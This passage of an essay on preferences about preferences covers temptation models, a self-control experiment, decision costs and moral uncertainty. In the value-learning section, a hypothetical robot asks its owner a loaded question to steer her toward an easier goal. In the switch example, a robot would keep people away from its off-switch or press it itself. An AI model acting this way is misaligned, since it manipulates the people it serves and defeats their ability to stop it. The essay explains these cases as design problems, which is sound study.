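It is harder to explain why a diner would prefer a shorter menu, since she could ignore the extra dishes. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed that her preferences change over time. In the morning she wants salad for lunch, but she knows she will want a burger by lunchtime, so she picks a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) explains her choice without assuming that her preferences change. She is worse off with a burger on the menu, even if she doesn't order it, because resisting it is unpleasant.

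They assumed that her ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it obeys a version of the independence axiom. This version also requires her to be indifferent to when she learns the result of a lottery, which Kreps and Porteus had not assumed. The new axiom, Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B.

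Set Betweenness follows from two assumptions about temptation. A dish that a diner doesn't choose can't make her better off, and only the most tempting dish on the menu can make her worse off. Suppose she would order the salad from a menu with both salad and a burger, although the burger tempts her more. Taking the burger off the menu can't hurt her, because she wasn't going to eat it, so a menu with only the salad is at least as good as one with both. A menu with both is at least as good as one with only the burger, because she could still order the burger and would face no greater temptation.

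Gul and Pesendorfer proved that someone's ranking of menus satisfies the four axioms exactly when a formula of this form represents it:

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here x and y each range over the options on menu A. The function u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, so Gul and Pesendorfer call it her commitment ranking. The function v measures how tempting an option is. At lunchtime she compromises between the two by choosing the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the one she chooses.

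Suppose the salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the burger has a u of 6 and a v of 3.

| Menu | What she eats | Its u + v | Highest v on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | Salad | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Burger only | Burger | 9 | 3 | 6 |

With both dishes on the menu, she eats the salad, since the burger's u + v is only 9. But resisting the burger lowers her utility by 3, so she would rather go to the restaurant that serves only salad. She also prefers having both dishes to having only the burger, because she expects to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer identify self-control by this pattern, in which the longer menu ranks strictly between the two shorter ones.

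If the burger's v rises to 5, its u + v is 11 and she orders it. The menu with both dishes is then worth 11 − 5, or 6, the same as the burger alone. The value can't fall below 6 however tempting the burger becomes, because giving in takes no effort. If resisting always takes too much effort, she chooses whatever tempts her most and judges the result by u.

Such a person picks the same menus as one of Strotz's people with changing preferences, but her welfare differs between the two accounts. In Strotz's account, a law that closes the burger restaurants helps her morning self, who wants salad, but frustrates her noon self, who wants a burger. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, she has only one set of preferences, and by those preferences the law makes her better off.

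### What the menus measure

An observer can learn u from menus with one dish, because they give her nothing to resist. The observer can then find v by adding tempting dishes. Adding the burger to the salad lowers the menu's value by 3 units, and if adding pizza instead would lower it by 2, the burger is more tempting than pizza by 1. These comparisons work only when she resists. If she gives in, the drop in value measures how much worse the burger is than the salad rather than how strongly it tempts her.

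Choices of menus also put u and v on a common scale, which separate rankings couldn't do for the dieter's enjoyment of cake and her guilt at picking it. If a theorist doubled v and left u alone, the burger's u + v would rise from 9 to 12. The formula would then imply that the woman gives in to temptation and is indifferent between a menu with both dishes and one with only the burger, but she strictly prefers the menu with both. So if someone sometimes resists temptation, u and v must share a unit, though each can have its own zero. If she never resists, a theorist can rescale them separately.

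Set Betweenness is the most vulnerable of the axioms. Suppose a dieter expects to crave either chocolate or crisps this evening, with equal probability, and knows that she will give in if the snack she craves is in the house. Broccoli is worth 10 to her and either snack is worth 6. A cupboard with broccoli and chocolate or with broccoli and crisps is worth 8, but a cupboard with all three is worth only 6, because she is certain to give in. The combined menu is worse than either of the two smaller ones, which Set Betweenness forbids.

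Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledged that random or cumulative temptations could have this effect, but excluded such cases to stay close to the standard theory. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini objected to this restriction and asked what behaviour temptation can explain in an otherwise standard agent. Guilt can also conflict with the restriction. Someone who would feel worse about eating a burger when she could have had a salad may prefer a restaurant that serves only burgers to one that serves both.

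### Whether this is a preference about preferences

A ranking of menus is a first-order preference by the definitions used so far. The menus are sets of ordinary options, and the ranking passes all three tests for a utility function because the menus are listed, the axioms are explicit and people can choose between menus.

The formula does suggest, though, that the woman sees no value in satisfying the craving itself. When she eats the most tempting dish on the menu, the burger, its v is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Giving in spares her the effort of resisting, but satisfying the craving adds nothing to the value of her lunch. She resembles Watson's man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and so believes he loses nothing by leaving them unsatisfied. If part of her thought the craving worth satisfying, the burger's u of 6 would already include that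 value.

Her choice of menu doesn't show that she disowns the craving or wishes she didn't have it. The formula assigns numbers only to menus, and "the same menu, without the craving" is not a menu. She may think burger cravings are good to have and still find them a nuisance on a working day. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would presumably avoid a room with the drug in it, but an addict who has no opinion of his craving might also avoid the room because he has a train to catch.

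Nehring (2006) made the link to the philosophers' vocabulary explicit in the title *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*. A toy model shows how self-control might involve a ranking of one's own rankings. Suppose that at lunchtime the woman can act on either of two orderings, one that puts the burger first and one that puts the salad first. She prefers to act on the salad-first ordering, but when a burger is on the menu, doing so takes effort that subtracts 3 units from the value of her meal. If both dishes are available, she gets 10 − 3 = 7 by making the effort and 6 otherwise, so she makes it. The salad restaurant is still worth 10 and the burger restaurant 6.

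The woman in the toy model chooses between her own preferences, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's woman only finds it unpleasant to turn down a burger. But both models give the same three numbers, so nobody could tell the women apart by watching where they have lunch.

Gul and Pesendorfer also considered preferences over pairs of a menu and the option chosen from it. These are formally the same objects as the acts of choosing that Ji ranks. But they warned that choices reveal only part of such a ranking. If the woman always takes the salad from a menu of salad, burger and pizza, no experiment can show whether she would rather have eaten the burger or the pizza from that menu. So they stated their main theorems about menus alone.

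### Menus that tempt

All of this assumes that the woman chooses her restaurant calmly. Noor (2010), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, objected that a menu can itself be tempting because of what is on it. Suppose she would give in to the burger, so she calmly values the restaurant with both dishes at 6 and the salad restaurant at 10. If the thought of tomorrow's burger adds 4.5 to the appeal of the restaurant with both dishes, she books it. An observer using Gul and Pesendorfer's test would conclude that burgers don't tempt her, and perhaps that she thinks they are better for her than salad.

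If she instead chooses a street of restaurants today, a restaurant tomorrow and a dish the day after, a street with a burger restaurant on it can tempt her for the same reason. Noor points out that this applies to menus of menus of any order, so adding earlier stages never guarantees a choice free of temptation.

He finds a related weakness in earlier models that extend Gul and Pesendorfer's theory over many periods. In some of them, menus tempt the agent in every period except the first, when she ranks them without temptation. The interpretation of everything that follows depends on that first ranking, and it isn't clear how anyone would observe it.

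Noor's alternative is to look at choices from a distance. We might do this by asking a friend who smokes how he would feel if his children smoked, to persuade him that his smoking is against his better judgement. Noor uses distance in time. He defines a person's normative preference, her view of what she should choose, as the ranking that her choices approach as the options are delayed further and further. If the woman books a month ahead, the burger may add only 1 to the appeal of the restaurant with both dishes, bringing it to 7, so she books the salad restaurant. In experiments on patience, people show a similar reversal when they take a small reward now over a larger one later, but choose the larger one when both are far off.

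In Noor's model, the value of today's options depends on the menus they lead to, whose value depends on later menus, and so on. His utility functions therefore appear on both sides of their own equations, as Alice's and Bob's did, and he uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that a solution exists. Because the model describes what the agent chooses in every period, an observer can test whether she predicts her own later choices correctly. Earlier models had to assume that she does.

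Noor's method needs a stable setting. If a person expects her tastes to change for ordinary reasons, her choices for next year will reflect that expectation as well as the absence of temptation. The distant view is also not always the better one. People agree to give talks six months ahead and regret it the week before. By Noor's definition, their normative preference is to give the talk and their reluctance is temptation, but some of them agreed when the talk was too far off for them to remember how much work it would be. The ranking he recovers is also a ranking of consumption and menus, so it shows what a person would choose from a distance but not which desires she would like to have.

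Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, model a person who starts out sure of her goals but has doubts at an intermediate stage, when she could commit herself. She then refuses the commitment and may later give in to the temptation it would have removed.

### The experiment with the story

To identify people who exercise self-control but find it takes effort, a researcher has to know both that they would prefer a shorter menu and what they do when they don't get it. Researchers can rarely observe both in the same person in everyday life. Toussaert (2018) observed both in a laboratory experiment with 120 participants at New York University, reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*.

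The experiment used gossip as the temptation. Each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then learned about a tedious task, in which they would watch a four-digit number that changed every second and, at five random moments, type the last number they had seen. Each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

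Participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave the participant the free choice regardless of the ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those the participant had ranked higher. This gave participants a reason to rank the menus honestly and let Toussaert see whether people who wanted no access would read the story when they had the choice. She also asked how much money they would pay, or how many extra minutes they would work, to move from one menu to another they had ranked higher.

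Random answers would put about nine people in each of the thirteen possible rankings. The main results were:

| Ranking of the menus | Participants, by ranking | Participants, after willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No access, then free choice, then certain access (self-control) | 43 (35.8%) | 28 (23.3%) |
| No access first, free choice and certain access tied (temptation without self-control) | 3 (2.5%) | 3 (2.5%) |
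| No access, then certain access, then free choice (possible guilt) | 8 (6.7%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| No access and free choice tied, then certain access (no temptation) | 11 (9.2%) | 36 (30%) |

In their initial rankings, 54 of the 120 participants showed temptation by ranking no access above both other menus. Another 41 ranked the free choice first, as Kreps's uncertain diner would, but about half of this preference for flexibility disappeared once Toussaert accounted for what people would pay.

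The self-control ranking alone doesn't prove that resisting takes effort. The woman at lunch might resist a burger effortlessly on some days and be unable to resist it on others. If she expects to eat it three times out of four, the restaurant with both dishes is worth a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 6, which is 7, the same as in Gul and Pesendorfer's example. To separate these explanations, Toussaert asked participants to predict whether someone with the same ranking would read the story, and paid them for correct guesses. Only one of the 43 people with the self-control ranking predicted that the other person would read it.

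They also predicted their own behavior well. Of the 27 who ended up with the free choice, one read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60 participants who had that choice. Among the 43, those who were interested in the story offered an average of 20 cents to replace the free choice with no access, and those who were not interested offered 7 cents. People who thought they might give in didn't offer more. The offers fit a wish to avoid the effort of resisting better than a fear of giving in, although the sums and the group are small.

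Being free to read the story may have hurt participants' performance, but the evidence for this was weaker. About 52% of participants without access to the story answered all five prompts correctly, against 32% of those who could choose whether to read it. The gap remained after Toussaert adjusted for their rankings, but it was only marginally significant, and she cautions that the study was too small to detect modest differences reliably. The setting may also have made the story easy to resist, because the experiment took place within two hours, there was little else to distract people, and reading the story had an obvious drawback.

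### Avoiding effort and wanting to be different

A participant who pays to remove the story may wish she were less nosy, or she may be happy to be nosy and only want to earn her $10 without being tempted. Toussaert's measures of belief and behaviour help to distinguish the effort of resisting from the fear of giving in, but they can't separate these two motives, because in both cases the participant expects to resist and pays to avoid the effort. Ji objects more broadly that people's preferences over outcomes strongly affect which menus they choose.

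A different offer might distinguish the two. Suppose the woman at lunch can go to the salad restaurant, or take a pill that removes her craving for the burger and go to the restaurant that serves both dishes. If the pill changes nothing else, both plans give her a salad without effort, and each is worth 10. Someone who only wants to avoid the effort should be indifferent between them. If she pays extra for the pill, that is some evidence that she wants to be free of the craving itself, unless she values the longer menu for another reason, such as eating with friends who like burgers.

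The pill would also have to wear off by the end of the restaurant booking, or she might buy it to save effort at later lunches. But a pill that wears off so soon hardly makes her a different sort of person. A fairer test would compare a permanent cure for the craving with a lifetime of restaurants without burgers, which is difficult to offer in a laboratory.

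## Deciding how to decide, 1991 to the present

A woman offered a permanent cure for a craving might judge it by its average effect or by the worst it could do to her. She may have a preference between these two decision criteria as well as between treatments. But she seems to need another criterion to choose between the two.

Moving up a level, to a choice between decision rules, doesn't always help. Take the earlier choice between $30 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If she maximises expected money, she takes the toss, which earns $50 on average but may leave her with nothing. If she guards against the worst case, she takes the $30. Whichever rule she uses to compare the two, she will pick that same rule, because the first has the higher average and the second has the better worst case. If she brings in a third rule to decide between them, she needs a reason to trust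 that one, much as Frankfurt needed a reason to stop at some order of desire.

### Lipman and the cost of thinking

Economists ran into this regress when they tried to allow for the effort of thinking. Savage pointed out in 1967 that, under expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should work the digit out, even if the computation costs more than the prize. An economist might assume instead that she picks the best method of deciding, taking the effort of thinking into account. But if the best action is too hard for her to work out, it is odd to assume that she can find the best method.

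*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) models the regress with examples such as a woman who can take either $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in one sense she knows the prize, but she hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty, so the woman regards both answers as possible even though one is logically impossible.

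Suppose she thinks the two answers equally likely, so that each option is worth $100 on average. If she tests the number first, she will get $100 or $200, an average of $150, minus the cost of the test. If she doesn't know that cost but thinks it equally likely to be $20 or $90, testing is worth $95 on average, and she should skip it. For $5, she could ask a programmer what the test would cost. Half the time she would learn that it costs $20, run it and expect $130. The other half she would skip it and expect $100. That averages $115, or $110 after she pays the programmer, so asking is her best option. This assumes that the programmer's answer is reliable, which she may also be unsure about.

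Lipman builds a decision maker's list of options in levels. The lowest level contains only her two possible actions. The next adds every way of thinking about which action to take, and the one after that adds every way of finding out about those ways of thinking. He asks whether the list is ever complete, meaning that it includes every way of resolving her uncertainty about the options on it. A complete list is a fixed point, because adding another level leaves it unchanged. Lipman argues that we can then assume she chooses the option that seems best to her. She doesn't have to go through the levels to make her choice, since the economist does that when building the model.

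### When the list is complete

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough under strict conditions. Each computation must have finitely many possible results and draw on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and there must be a limit on how many steps she can take.

Without these conditions, she could plan to investigate something new at level 1, then something new at level 2, and so on forever. This plan isn't on the list at any finite level, because it always goes on to a higher one. Even a two-step plan can be missing from the list at every finite level. If her first computation has infinitely many possible results, she can respond to the nth result by investigating level n.

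Lipman therefore continues past the finite levels using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. There is a first level above all the finite ones, then another above that, and so on. This process eventually completes the list of plans because the number of different courses a single plan can take has a limit, though possibly an infinite one. Some transfinite levels are so high that the levels any single plan draws on must stop somewhere below them. Every plan she could form at such a level has already appeared at a lower one, so the list is complete.

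Lipman's proof also caps the number of aspects of her uncertainty that one computation can draw on, though the cap may be infinite. Without such a cap, she might be able to test for every subset of the possibilities. Because a set always has more subsets than members, each round would then add more options than her existing uncertainty could describe, and the list would never be complete.

The theorem proves that a complete list exists but doesn't show how to write one down. It takes the woman's perception of her options as given, and Lipman says that explaining where such perceptions come from is a separate, difficult problem. He also notes that no procedure on the list can resolve her uncertainty about that procedure.

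His premise that people choose what seems best to them is also open to question. He defends it by arguing that we can't hope to predict behaviour based purely on whim. But a woman who thinks a run would be best but stays on the sofa isn't acting on a whim, and her friends may easily predict that she'll stay there.

Lipman's model treats ways of deciding as further items in the domain of one utility function. This removes the regress for someone who has a single standard and finds it hard to apply. It doesn't help the woman who can't decide between going by averages and going by worst cases, because she has two standards for ranking those items.

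### Weighting rival values

Someone with two standards can give each a probability of being the right one. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) argued that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should treat this much as they treat uncertainty about facts. In his example, a doctor has one dose of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. She can cure the man, cure both chimpanzees, or split the dose, which almost cures the man and half cures each chimpanzee. She thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or to matter as much as human welfare.

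| Option | Value if chimpanzees don't matter | Value if they matter equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure the man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the dose | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Cure the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

(MacAskill's own table has a 0 for curing the man if chimpanzees matter, but the values he gives for the patients add up to 100.)

Splitting the dose isn't the best option according to either theory, but it seems reckless to choose anything else. MacAskill's rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the score that each theory gives an option by the probability of that theory, and adds up the results:

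V(A) = p₁u₁(A) + p₂u₂(A) + …

He calls this sum the option's expected choice-worthiness and says people should choose the option with the highest sum. The formula has the same form as expected utility, except that the probabilities are assigned to theories about what matters.

Some choices can be made without the sum. MacAskill describes a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but isn't sure. The risotto is better according to one of her theories and no worse according to the other, so she should order it whatever numbers are used in the theories.

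### Changing the units changes the choice

When the theories disagree, the answer can depend on their units. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who could donate her money to a malaria charity or give it to her family. She has a 40% credence in a theory that scores the charity at 1,000 and her family at 10, and a 60% credence in one that scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The charity's expected score is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40, or 424, and her family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60, or 40.

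But the unit of each theory is arbitrary, as it was for the ice cream. Multiplying both of the second theory's scores by 50 doesn't change what that theory implies about the two options, but it does change the sum:

| Second theory's scores multiplied by | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 40 |
| 33 | 1,192 | 1,192 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 1,804 |

Above 33, she should give the money to her family. Changing a theory's zero doesn't affect the choice here, since adding 100 to both of its scores adds 60 to both sums.

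One could fix the units by convention. The Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the general task as finding a function that takes the agent's available strategies and her probabilities for different utility functions, and returns a single utility function, unique up to its zero and unit. For example, we could rescale each theory's scores so that its worst available option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Giving the money to the lottery winner's family then scores 0.6 and giving it to the charity scores 0.4, so her family gets the money.

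This convention makes her choice depend on options she would never take. Suppose she could also burn the money, which scores 0 on both of the original scales. On the stretched scales, the charity scores 1 and her family 0.01 under the first theory, while the charity scores about 0.67 and her family 1 under the second. The charity's weighted score is then 0.8 and her family's is about 0.6, so she should give to the charity if burning the money is an option and to her family if it isn't.

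Makins proposes that she ask how much she would desire an option if each theory were true, rather than how much value each theory assigns to it. Her answers are on a single scale because they all measure the strength of her own desires. To find the scale, we might ask how sure she would have to be of the family theory before she gave the money to her family. With Makins's original numbers, the answer is about 98%. If she says 50%, she cares much more about the family theory's verdict than those numbers imply.

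This proposal also works for theories that have no numbers. The Ten Commandments give no measure of how much worse theft is than coveting, but a person can say how strongly she would want to avoid each if the Commandments were true. The proposal also makes an extreme theory less likely to determine the choice. Suppose a man is 99% sure that eating meat is better than not eating it by 1 unit, and gives 1% probability to a theory on which it is worse by 1,000. The sum for eating meat is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the result depends on a theory he thinks is almost certainly false. Under Makins's proposal, the 1,000 counts only if he would care that much were that theory true.

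The drawback is that morality counts only as far as the person cares about it. A selfish man might be certain that he ought to give away his fortune but have little desire to do so. Makins can accept this because he is writing about what it is rational for someone to do given her own ends. MacAskill wanted to know what people ought to do all things considered, and the selfish man's lack of interest seems irrelevant to that question.

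### Learning which values to have

Daniel Dewey proposed a similar formula in 2011 for artificial agents that learn their goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes his proposal to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with probabilities that depend on its history of actions and observations. As the forum discussion *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent considers each possible future, scores it with the probabilities that it would assign to the utility functions if that future came about, and picks the action with the highest expected score. If h is a possible history and U a candidate utility function, an action is worth:

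Σ P(h) × Σ P(U given h) × U(h)

The first sum covers the histories that might follow the action, and the second covers the candidates.

The second probability depends on h, so the agent's actions can affect which values it ends up with. For example, suppose a household robot is unsure whether its owner wants a clean house or a novel, and gives each a probability of one half. It can score 10 by cleaning if she wants a clean house, but only 2 by writing if she wants a novel. If it asks her a neutral question and does what she says, it expects to score 6. Now suppose it could phrase the question so that she always says "clean the house", and its learning rule treats whatever she says as what she wants. It would then expect to score 10 by asking the loaded question, so it would choose that one.

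The robot prefers to have the goal that is easier to satisfy. This is a preference about preferences, but only as a means to a higher score, like the car salesman's wish to like knick-knacks. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this problem arises for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

The fault lies in the robot's learning rule, not in the use of probabilities. A better rule would treat the owner's wishes as a fact that the robot's questions can't change. Her reply to a loaded question would then be no evidence, and the probabilities would stay at one half. Assuming that cleaning scores 0 if she wants a novel, the robot would clean the house after a loaded question and expect to score 5. It expects 6 from the neutral question, so it would now have a reason to ask honestly.

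### What a utility function can include

Writers don't always agree on what to call the result of these formulas. On an online forum, one commenter used "utility function" for everything about a person's preferences, including her preferences about preferences, and then wondered whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utility covers these higher-order preferences. Another replied that as far as he knew it doesn't, and that "utility function" is the wrong name for someone's whole way of reflecting on her values.

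The second commenter wasn't entirely sure, but suggested a way to include them. One could add the person's uncertainty about her preferences to the description of the world and extend her utility function to cover the longer descriptions. Learning about morality would then mean updating beliefs, like learning about the weather.

Each position is right for some sets of consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function as one that assigns numbers to a set of consequences, and the axioms don't restrict what a consequence can be. If the lottery winner's consequences are just "the charity gets the money" and "my family gets the money", her utility function can't represent her doubts about morality. If they are "the charity gets the money and the first theory is true" and so on, it assigns a number to each combination.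 The four axioms then have to hold for lotteries over these longer descriptions, including gambles on which moral theory is true.

Nobody can pay out on such a gamble, because nobody can check which theory is true. Her donations alone don't reveal the numbers either. If she gives to the charity, she may think the first theory likely, or think it unlikely but care a great deal about what it implies. Kreps had the same difficulty with his diner's moods.

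The commenter's suggestion also changes the subject slightly, from having a preference about one's preferences to being unsure what to value. The smoker may be certain both that she prefers smoking and that she wishes she preferred abstaining. To represent that wish, a theorist has to include what she prefers in the description of the world, as Jeffrey did.

In *Meta-utility function*, Yudkowsky uses that term for a framework that combines several simple utility functions into a more complicated one. One of his examples is an agent that follows different utility functions depending on whether someone has pressed a switch. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each cup of tea it makes while the switch is up. If someone presses the switch, it gets 3 points for standing still and none for making tea. The combined function gives 5 points to an outcome with five cups and no press, and 3 points to one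 in which the robot stops after a press.

Each of these numbers is the utility of an outcome, so the robot has a single utility function over outcomes that include whether the switch is pressed. "Meta" describes how a designer built that function, no part of which scores utility functions. The robot still has a preference about which rule it follows. If it could make five cups, it would try to keep people away from the switch, and if it could make only two, it would press the switch itself. To prevent both, a designer has to give the robot the same utility whether or not the switch is pressed, which is the aim of "utility indifference", another of Yudkowsky's examples.

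Designers who train agents by reward can face the same question of scale. Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* describes a trend towards giving an agent moral goals, sometimes by combining them with its other goals into one reward function. The agent's behaviour then depends partly on how many points of ordinary reward the designer treats as equal to one point of moral reward.

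### Averaging all the way up

The lottery winner may also doubt that she should average. One alternative, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory she finds most plausible. She finds the family theory most plausible, at 60%, so she would give the money to her family, whereas she would give it to the charity if she averaged using Makins's original numbers. If she isn't sure which of these second-order rules is right, she may need a third-order rule for choosing between them, and a fourth-order rule if she is unsure about the third.

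*Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, a thesis by van Capelleveen (2022), describes three main ways philosophers have dealt with this regress. Some, such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that people should take their uncertainty about norms into account at all. Others say that a single second-order rule applies to everyone. A third group, including Philip Trammell, accepts an infinite hierarchy of rules and argues that people can still reach a decision.

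Trammell's solution (2021) uses a fixed point. Suppose a woman has a job offer that scores 9 by one criterion and 3 by another. Each criterion also has a rule for combining the two scores when she is unsure which criterion is right. The first criterion's rule weights the scores 0.8 and 0.2, and the second's weights them 0.4 and 0.6. At the next order, the first criterion's score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3, or 7.8, and the second's is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3, or 5.4. The criteria still disagree, so she applies the same weights to the new scores, and so on.

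| Order | First criterion | Second criterion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7.32 | 6.36 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 7.13 | 6.74 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 6.90 | 0.15 |
| Limit | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Each round shrinks the gap between the two scores to 40% of its previous size, because the two criteria give the first score weights of 0.8 and 0.4, a difference of 0.4. The limit is 7 because two-thirds of the first score plus one-third of the second equals 7 in every row. At the start, for example, the scores are 9 and 3, which gives 6 + 1. The woman can therefore find the answer with one short calculation instead of working through infinitely many rounds.

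The result can settle her decision. Suppose her present job scores 6.5 by both criteria. The offer first scores 9 by one criterion and 3 by the other, but by the third order both of its scores are above 6.5, so she accepts it. If she had simply averaged 9 and 3, the offer would have scored 6 and she would have turned it down.

The two jobs may also tie in the limit without tying at any finite order. If her present job scores exactly 7, then at every finite order the first criterion favours the offer and the second favours staying, but in the limit the two jobs are equally good.

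Trammell shows where such weights can come from. In one example, a person is equally unsure between a rule that takes the expected score and a cautious rule that takes the midpoint between the expected score and the lowest possible score. The first rule gives each rule's verdict a weight of ½, while the cautious rule gives ¼ to the higher verdict and ¾ to the lower. An act with an even chance of being worth 0 or 1 scores ½ by the first rule and ¼ by the second, and with repeated averaging both scores converge to ⅓.

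### What the fixed point requires

Trammell proves that the scores converge if the person gives positive probability to only finitely many rules and four further conditions hold. Every rule must give an answer in every case. A small change in a rule's input scores must produce only a small change in its output score. If the rules give an option different scores, its final score must lie strictly between the highest and lowest of them. And the same rule must be correct at every order, so that the person can use the same probabilities throughout.

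Without the conditions about small changes and identical orders, the gap could keep narrowing but never close. Suppose the weights vary, so that the first round closes half of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, the third an eighth, and so on. The gap for the job offer would shrink at every order but never fall below about 1.7. Trammell handles such cases as Lipman did, by continuing past the finite orders. If the person then keeps to a finite number of complete rules at each order and always lands strictly between them, the scores must eventually meet.

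The most demanding condition is that the final score lies strictly between the rules' scores. Suppose the second criterion gives weight only to itself, so it scores the job offer at 3 in every round. Under the first criterion, the woman compromises by a fifth of the remaining difference each round, so its score falls from 9 to 7.8, 6.84 and 6.07, and approaches 3 until she has in effect conceded everything. If both criteria give weight only to themselves, the scores stay at 9 and 3 in every round.

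Trammell calls such rules "stubborn" and acknowledges how much trouble they cause. One is the rule that scores an option by its worst possible result. In his example, one act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, while another is certain to be worth 0.0001. A person is 99% confident in expected value and 1% confident in the worst-case rule, at every order. The first act's score by expected value is 0.99 at the first order, 0.99 × 0.99 at the second, and so on. After 917 orders it is below 0.0001, so she should choose the second act, which is absurd. If she also gives some weight to the rule that scores an option by its best possible result, the range of scores never narrows.

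Trammell is unwilling to rule out stubborn rules completely. He shows that the scores can still meet if, every so often on the way up, she reaches an order at which she considers only rules that compromise. But it is hard to see why someone who takes the worst-case rule seriously at the first order would dismiss it at the hundredth.

A common scale is also essential. MacAskill had constructed an example in which the regress cycles. A woman thinks there is an 18 in 23 chance that act B is better than act A by 1, and a 5 in 23 chance that A is better than B by 4. Her confidence is 18 in 23 in expected value and 5 in 23 in a cautious rule that takes square roots before averaging. By expected value, A is better by 2/23. By the cautious rule, B is better by 8/23. If she now chooses a new unit, so that 2/23 counts as 1, there is an 18 in 23 chance that A is better by 1 and a 5 in 23 chance that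 B is better by 4. This is her original problem with the acts swapped, and they will swap again at every order.

Trammell replies that she may not choose a new unit at each order. In his framework, a rule's score for an act is what the act would be worth to her if she knew the rule was right, so the scores at every order are on the same scale. He also excludes the square-root rule, because its advice depends on the unit she happens to use for her original scores. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean the hierarchy can't supply the common scale that the lottery winner was missing, so she needs one before she starts.

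The weights in this solution reflect how likely a person thinks each criterion is to be correct and what each implies about disagreement, not her preferences about criteria. For example, a cautious woman may be convinced that going by averages is correct and still be glad that she finds it hard to do.

### The case against the hierarchy

Van Capelleveen argues that an infinite hierarchy can leave a person with no permissible option. He considers people whose evidence is so poor that they can give only a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 60%, and so can't calculate a single expected value. Philosophers have proposed several rival principles for such people. These principles specify which options are permissible but don't necessarily score them.

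In van Capelleveen's central case, the principles that a person takes seriously disagree at every order about which options are permissible, so the hierarchy never establishes that any option is permissible. But every principle she has any confidence in, at any order, permits at least one option. She can therefore be certain that some option is permissible, even though a theory based only on her beliefs about principles permits none.

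This doesn't contradict Trammell's theorem, because he assumes that every rule gives each option a score on a common scale. Nobody can average "permissible" and "impermissible" the way the woman averaged 9 and 3. But this assumption reduces the number of people the theorem can help, since many people who are unsure how to decide are also unsure whether options have such scores.

The regress could instead stop at the second order. Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, accepts that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about norms, but denies that it has to be a first-order norm, such as a moral theory. On his view, it can be a second-order norm about how to act given one's beliefs about what is right. The lottery winner would then have to take into account her doubts about charity and family, but doubting the second-order norm wouldn't excuse her from following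 it.

Van Capelleveen thinks stopping there is arbitrary. In the cases he studies, the second-order principles are variations on the first-order ones, so someone who is unsure about the first-order principles will probably have the same doubts about the second-order ones. It would be strange if only the first set of doubts affected what she should do. He concludes that, for choices with such vague probabilities, people should follow whichever first-order principle is correct, even if they have no idea which one is.

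## Can higher-order preferences be reduced to ordinary ones? 1992 to 2020

Van Capelleveen wanted to stop the regress of decision criteria at the first order. Preferences may not create a regress at all, because a preference about preferences might just be an ordinary preference about an outcome described in enough detail. For example, the outcome "she smokes" can be described more finely as "she smokes, and she prefers smoking." Anyone who ranks outcomes described this finely is already ranking preferences too.

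### The smoker's four states

There are four combinations of what the smoker prefers and what she does. Suppose that her present ranking gives them these utilities:

| | She smokes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 5 | 1 |
| She prefers abstaining | 0 | 8 |

A smoker assigns a utility of 5 to smoking when she has a craving and 1 to abstaining when she has one, so she smokes as long as the craving lasts. She assigns her highest utility, 8, to abstaining without the craving. As in Jeffrey's model, a single utility function over four outcomes (smoking or abstaining, with or without the craving) therefore represents both her first-order preference for smoking and her wish to be rid of that preference.

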